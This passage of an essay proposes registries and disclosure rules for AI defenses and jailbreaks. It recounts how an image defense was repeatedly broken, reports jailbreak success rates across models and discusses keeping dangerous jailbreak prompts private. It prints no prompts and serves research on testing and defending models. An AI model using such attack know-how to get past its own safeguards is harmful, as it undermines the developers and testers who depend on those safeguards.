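Diallo and Patras said they had released incomplete code, and published a new version with a component that their paper hadn't described. They said the component wasn't fundamental and had been left out for lack of space. Carlini argued that it couldn't be both unimportant and necessary to stop the attack, and broke the new version by changing one line. Diallo and Patras then said they had another fix. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks, but neither he nor the conference's program chairs could get the code or a description. The code arrived in late May with about 300 lines changed, and Carlini broke the defense again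 by disabling one line.

This is only Carlini's account, and he agrees that researchers may fix bugs in their code. But by the end of May, "Sabre" could mean any of three programs, and the paper described at most one of them. A registry should give each version its own entry so that a fix for the latest attack doesn't hide the earlier breaks.

A reader of Diallo and Patras' paper would not learn about the break from it, because the attack came later. The bibliography dblp lists the paper's title and page numbers but doesn't mention the break either. The reader would have to search for later work or happen to find Carlini's post. A link from the paper to a registry entry would solve this.

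A simple automatic check on a registry's entry form could also have caught the impossible result before publication by rejecting any claim above 10% at that limit. The same check would have stopped a paper from the previous year's conference. It claimed that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time even when allowed to change each pixel by 2.5, although no pixel can change by more than 1.

### Why people don't register

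Defenders gain little by registering. Once a conference has accepted their paper, they have most of the credit they will get for the defense. A registry entry invites people to break the defense and makes any failure easier to find. RobustBench offers a place in its ranking as a reward, but only a place near the top is worth advertising.

Attackers can sometimes publish a successful break, but a failed attack usually earns them nothing. Carlini thinks hundreds or perhaps thousands of people could break defenses like Sabre, and is surprised that dozens aren't racing to do it. He has offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks the next image defense at one of four top security conferences before he publishes his own attack. The prize is small, but breaking Sabre took only a one-line change.

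Private bounties keep even more of the evidence out of a registry. OpenAI's confidentiality agreements cover every finding, so participants can't report to a registry that they spent 50 hours on a model and failed. Only the company can publish the results, and it has little reason to do so if the attacks succeeded.

### How to get people to register

The easiest remedy is to make registration a condition of winning a prize. Organizers already know the threat model, the version and the results, so they can fill in most of each entry. The rules can require defenders to register before the contest and attackers to approve a short description before they are paid. This adds almost no work, but it covers only defenses that enter contests.

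Rewarding failed attempts would provide information that no registry now collects reliably. An organizer could pay $200 for each documented failure, up to $2,000 per defense. But people may submit attacks that could never have worked. In Chao and colleagues' tests, an automated attack called PAIR succeeded 0% of the time on Llama-2 both with and without a defense, so its failure wasn't evidence that the defense worked. On Vicuna, the same attack succeeded 69% of the time without a defense and 0% with one particular defense, which is much more informative. The organizer should therefore pay for a failed jailbreak only if the same method works on the undefended model. For image classifiers, the attack should succeed once the limit on changes to the image is removed.

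Conferences could reach far more defenses than contests do by requiring every paper that proposes a defense to include a claim in standard form, a frozen copy of the code and a link to a registry entry. They should ask for these before acceptance, since the program chairs in the Sabre case couldn't obtain the code afterward. Carlini describes reviewers as overworked volunteers, so software should do most of the checking.

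A conference rule could still produce hundreds of entries that nobody attacks, which would repeat RobustML's problem on a larger scale. The registry should run a standard set of attacks on every entry, as RobustBench does, and list the entries that people have spent the fewest hours attacking. It also needs someone to keep old code running and respond to disputes. A sponsor that can spend $50,000 on prizes could reasonably pay for part of that person's time.

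### Jailbreaks that are too dangerous to publish

Chao and colleagues publish their jailbreak prompts in full. They argue that the code for most attacks is already public, that search engines can find most of the information the prompts extract, and that developers can use the prompts to train safer models. They also shared their results with leading AI companies before the release.

Those are good reasons to publish a prompt that makes a 2023 chatbot write a phishing email. They are much weaker for a new jailbreak that gets detailed help with a biological weapon from a current model. The prompt may not be public anywhere else, and the model may explain things that a search engine wouldn't. A model trained on published prompts can also learn to refuse those particular prompts without becoming harder to attack in other ways.

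The public part of such an entry could give the date, the model version, the number of forbidden questions answered, a severity rating, the hours of work and whether the developer has confirmed the break. The developer and a government testing center could keep the prompt and the outputs private. For some jailbreaks, even a general description of the technique would let others reproduce it, so the registry should withhold the description until the developer has a fix.

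The finder can also publish a single digital fingerprint of the prompt and some random text together. In a dispute, the finder can reveal the prompt and the random text to a judge, who can check that the prompt hasn't changed. The random text prevents outsiders from confirming a guess at a short prompt. A fingerprint can't show that the prompt worked, so someone trustworthy still has to run it.

### Retesting a private collection

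A company with a private collection of jailbreaks can publish how many still work on each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 0DIN, the AI bug bounty program, ran such a test on three Claude models.

Of the collection's jailbreaks, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing, so 11 is a minimum. The decline is probably real, since the number had already fallen on Opus 4.8, but its size is uncertain. Hall doesn't give the size of the collection or how many jailbreaks 0DIN had tried on Fable 5 when access ended. 0DIN also sells a tool for this kind of testing.

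Retesting old jailbreaks is an easy way to check whether a developer has fixed known weaknesses. It can't measure resistance to new attacks, and UK AISI's testers developed a new jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours. 0DIN could make its results more useful without revealing any prompts by publishing how many jailbreaks it tried, the type of each one and the date it entered the collection. An outside auditor could then rerun a random sample of the jailbreaks.

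### Shared reports of AI flaws

One jailbreak may work on models from several companies, but someone who reports it to one company cannot be sure the others will hear of it. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) announced a proposal by 34 experts in machine learning, law, security and policy. The proposal calls for protection for independent researchers, a standard for reporting flaws, and shared infrastructure to coordinate the reports.

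HackerOne, which sells bug bounty programs, supported the proposal. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets see potential in adapting the methods security teams already use to manage software vulnerabilities. Companies can adopt the first part of the proposal by using HackerOne's standard safe-harbor statement of January 2026.

The rest shows fewer signs of progress. During the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Amazon, Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to share a report or judge its severity. Anthropic later drafted a severity scale, but it covers only part of the problem because a rating doesn't determine who receives the prompt.

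Contest organizers can share reports without waiting for an industry-wide system. Under the sharing rule in Dziemian and colleagues' prompt-injection contest, a company might not see an attack that had beaten a competitor's closed model, even if the attack would also work on the company's own models. An organizer could rerun each successful attack on every participating company's models and send the prompt to every company whose models it breaks.
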